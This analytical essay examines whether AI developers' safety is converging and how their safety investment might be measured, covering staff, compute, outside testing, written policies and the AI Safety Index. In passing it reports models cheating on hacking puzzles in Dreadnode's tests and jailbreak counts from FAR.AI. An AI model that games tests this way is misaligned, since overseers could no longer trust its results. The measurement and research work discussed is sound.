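This doesn't mean that a developer closes half of its gap with each release, because the leader also improves and each developer has its own constant. Suppose that the leader gains 30 points between releases, and another developer gains a constant 6 points plus 0.48 times its gap. If that developer starts 100 points behind, it gains 54 points and the gap falls to 76. The next release reduces the gap to about 64. The gap eventually settles at 50, where the developer gains 6 + 24 = 30 points per release, the same as the leader. A developer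 with a higher constant would settle closer to the leader. Economists call this conditional convergence, and it allows permanent differences between developers.

The estimate may also be somewhat high, because noise can look like catching up and because estimating a separate constant from only a few releases tends to exaggerate the effect. Raman and colleagues checked for noise and concluded that it doesn't explain the result on its own.

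The gap between the top model and the 10th also fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the 50th fell by 66%. Some of this narrowing could come from new entrants, since the 10th best model is usually closer to the top when there are more models. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Yet some differences in developers' strengths persisted. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the developer was either better in every quarter than expected from its overall level or worse in every quarter.

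Whether safety should follow the same course depends on how much competition rewards it. In the theoretical part of their paper, Raman and colleagues derive a minimum rate of catching up:

β = pμ ÷ (M + pμ)

Here p rises with how much competition rewards improvement, μ measures how much room a lagging developer has to improve, and M measures how quickly further investment becomes more expensive. If pμ equals M, a developer makes up at least half of its gap in each period, before counting the leader's own progress. If p falls to a tenth of that level, the guaranteed share drops to 9%. The model is about capability, but the same reasoning suggests that published safety methods won't help lagging developers catch up much if customers barely notice the difference in safety.

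Nobody appears to have estimated such a coefficient for safety. The closest study is *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models gave substantially fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, Mistral's gave slightly fewer, and Alibaba's gave slightly more. Claude models refused most often in both rounds, which contributed to their low harmfulness scores. One change per developer is too little data to distinguish catching up from chance or to estimate where each developer's gap would settle.

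## Records of what developers put into safety

AISI and FAR.AI both attribute strong safeguards to developers' effort, but neither measured that effort. Testing the claim requires a measure of investment that doesn't depend on how safely the models behave.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) summarizes how people in AI safety usually rank companies by the resources they devote to it. Anthropic comes first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba last. These people have also used the models and read their test results, so the companies' reputations partly reflect how the models behave and aren't an independent measure of investment.

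### Staff

In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 and xAI had two or three. These figures come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

That leaves about 170 staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, fewer than at OpenAI alone. Either Anthropic's reputation as the biggest investor in safety is wrong, at least when measured by staff, or the count covers different jobs at different companies. Mentat notes that the column does not define the category. An engineer who trains a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones might count at one company but not at another, and a company that spreads safety work across all its teams will seem to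 do less than one with a separate safety department.

Companies could disclose the sizes of their safety teams, but most haven't. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked how many technical staff worked in each safety team. Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai (Zhipu) gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

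The figure for xAI fits the investment explanation, since Grok 4.5 was the easiest of FAR.AI's four models to jailbreak. But Grok's biological safeguards improved greatly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. If only a handful of people did that work, what safety staff work on may matter more than how many there are. xAI may also have hired more safety staff after Olson's count.

Job advertisements are easier to count than staff. The research group Epoch AI found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. These figures don't mean that either company is hiring fewer safety researchers. If a company goes from 100 open roles with 10 in safety to 300 with 20 in safety, the share of safety roles falls from 10% to 7% even though their number doubles. Epoch AI warns that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or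 none.

### Computing power and delays

Anthropic has published an estimate of the computing power it uses for safety. Its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers divide their computing power, among other things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

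OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research computing, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI invests three times as much. High overhead can also mean that the monitoring is inefficient. If OpenAI found a way to catch the same misconduct with half the computing power, its measured investment would fall but its models would be just as safe.

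Developers also delay their models for safety, which a budget may not show. Constantin reports that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training by August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026, in Chinese) reports that at the end of November Anthropic postponed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure that it met safety standards. By this measure, OpenAI was ahead in August, but Anthropic might have overtaken it by December.

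Some of the largest sums have little to do with a developer's own models. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says its foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes support for independent testing. That money could make the whole industry safer without making OpenAI's models any safer than its competitors' models.

### Published research and testing before release

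Anyone can count published papers, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies by the share of theirs that concerns safety. But this share depends on how much of its other research a company publishes. If a company that publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others withholds 60 of the others, its safety share rises from 20% to 50% without any new safety work. The count also misses safety research that companies keep private.

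Developers often name the outside testers who examine their models before release, so this testing also leaves a public record. In an evidence sheet from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists who tested which models and on what terms. One entry names at least nine organisations, including METR, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and AISI.

A developer can list many outside testers even if their testing was shallow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A tester who spends two days with the finished product counts the same on such a list as one who spends two months with the bare model. The timing of outside tests also varies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests were complete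 only after a period of broad internal use.

Developers describe their tests in the reports that accompany new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Such comparisons measure how well developers document their testing, and a developer could test thoroughly but write little about it.

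### Whether developers act on the findings

Tests make a model safer only if the developer does something about the results. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether companies do. The researchers collected 449 reports on leading models by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. They narrowed the findings down in steps:

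| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Findings of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

A response counted only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model or adding a safeguard, and said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Companies may fix some weaknesses without announcing it, partly because an announcement can help attackers. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding, and the true share could be much lower.

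The Belfer Center figures combine all developers, so they don't show which ones respond more often. Each developer's response rate would be a good measure of its investment in safety, because fixing a reported weakness takes work. But 25 documented responses are too few to compare many developers, and the developers that outsiders test most will also have the most findings to answer. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 hazards, and just one case involved binding action.

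### Written safety policies

METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

Each company can be scored by counting how many of the nine elements it has. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Nvidia and Naver five, and Cohere four. Half of the companies have the maximum score, so it can't explain differences among those six.

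*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) avoids this ceiling by grading how good the policies are. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use at its peers would score 54%. The policies are public, so a lack of shared knowledge can't explain why every company scores so far below 54%. Many commitments are also too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

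A company can also withdraw a commitment. METR counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

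### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety (plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities)
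- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The institute gathered public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, along with the survey answers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

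The table shows the results alongside two measurements of how the companies' models behave. FAR.AI's column gives the number of universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks. Dreadnode's column gives the average cheating rate on hacking puzzles when nobody had told the models not to cheat.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for current harms | Universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) | Cheating rate (Dreadnode) |
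|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | 0 | 44.2% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | 0 | 33.3% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | 18 | 21.7% |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | Not tested | Not tested |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | Not tested | 30.4% |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | C− | Not tested | 32.6% |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 63 | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | Not tested | 17.4% |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not tested | Not tested |

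The index's ranking completely matches the results of FAR.AI's jailbreak test. But with only four companies and a tie for first place, a random ranking would match this well one time in twelve.

Dreadnode's results, which cover seven of the companies, show the opposite relationship. The rank correlation between a company's score and its models' restraint is −0.5, so companies with better grades tended to have models that cheated more. This could easily be due to chance, because with seven companies a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant. When a severe warning told the models not to cheat, the correlation was about zero. The index can therefore look like an excellent predictor or a useless one, depending on which test is chosen.

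The index also mixes investment with outcomes. Its current harms domain includes models' results on public safety tests and harmful incidents involving the companies' products. The experts gave xAI a failing grade in this domain partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Without the domain, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba instead of behind them, but the order of the top three wouldn't change.

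Openness affects the grades as well. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of these is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. A secretive company that invested heavily in safety would get a low grade.

The grades are limited evidence, but they show no convergence. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the previous edition in December 2025, Cumming (2025) wrote that the top performers were widening the gap. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta has risen since. Anthropic stayed at C+, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the survey this time. The institute also added two indicators and an expert, which may have affected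 the grades.

### How much safety a developer can afford

Investment and capability may not be separate causes of safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives each developer a safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will give up for safety. If each gain in usefulness matters less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will give up more usefulness for safety even if it doesn't care more about safety.

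Suppose that two developers each value u units of usefulness at √u. A safety measure would cost 10 units, and both value the added safety at 0.6. The weaker developer has 50 units and would lose

√50 − √40 = 0.75

which is more than 0.6, so it does without the measure. The stronger one has 100 units and would lose

√100 − √90 = 0.51

so it adopts the measure. Safety would then rise with capability across the industry, but only because capability had paid for the investment.

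Competition can reverse the stronger developer's decision. Suppose that falling behind a rival adds 0.3 to its loss because customers leave. If its best rival has 80 units, the developer can drop to 90 and still lead, so it adopts the measure. If the rival has 95, dropping to 90 would put the developer behind and bring its total loss to 0.81, so it doesn't adopt the measure. The safety budget therefore depends on the developer's lead as well as its capability. Redwood Research argues that capability advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking, so a gain in capability raises the safety budget less than one might expect.

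A filter that takes a fixed amount of work is less of a burden for a large developer. But if monitoring reduces any model's usefulness by a tenth, the weaker developer in the example would lose 0.36 and the stronger one 0.51. The stronger developer would then have more reason to refuse the monitoring, unless it also valued safety more because its model could do more damage.

Anthropic's recent decisions fit both sides of this argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone and a warning that it will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its research. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run anyway. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained leading model to improve later ones. InfoQ reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to make every company wait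 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may be starting small, but its shorter wait is what one would expect if a company gives up less when its rivals don't have to do the same.

A bigger safety budget doesn't always make a model safer. Redwood Research explains that its conceptual model works when a developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff may instead choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them. Two developers could therefore spend the same amount on safety and end up with models that differ greatly in how safe they are.

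### Data for a real test

A proper test of whether safety depends on investment would need records of what each developer put into safety for every release, including staff time, computing power for safety training and tests, the cost of running monitors, and delays. The figures should be separate for each safety property, because money spent on biological safeguards can't explain how often a model cheats. Developers would also need common rules for dividing shared costs, since one filter may protect several models.

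Figures for spending per release would let researchers compare each developer with itself over time. If eight developers each reported on six releases, there would be 40 changes from one release to the next. A correlation between changes in spending and changes in safety would then be statistically significant above about 0.31, compared with 0.58 for a single comparison of twelve developers. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because changes at the same developer aren't independent. Developers would also have to record their spending before the final tests, because they may spend more in response to a serious weakness that the tests reveal.

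Test results from before and after safety work would show how much safer the spending made the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both. Researchers could then distinguish a developer whose model needed little correction from one that spent heavily to fix a dangerous model.

Outsiders would have to check the figures, because a company could relabel ordinary product work as safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify companies' safety claims. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power. That would provide checked figures for one developer, but comparing developers would require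 the same from its competitors.
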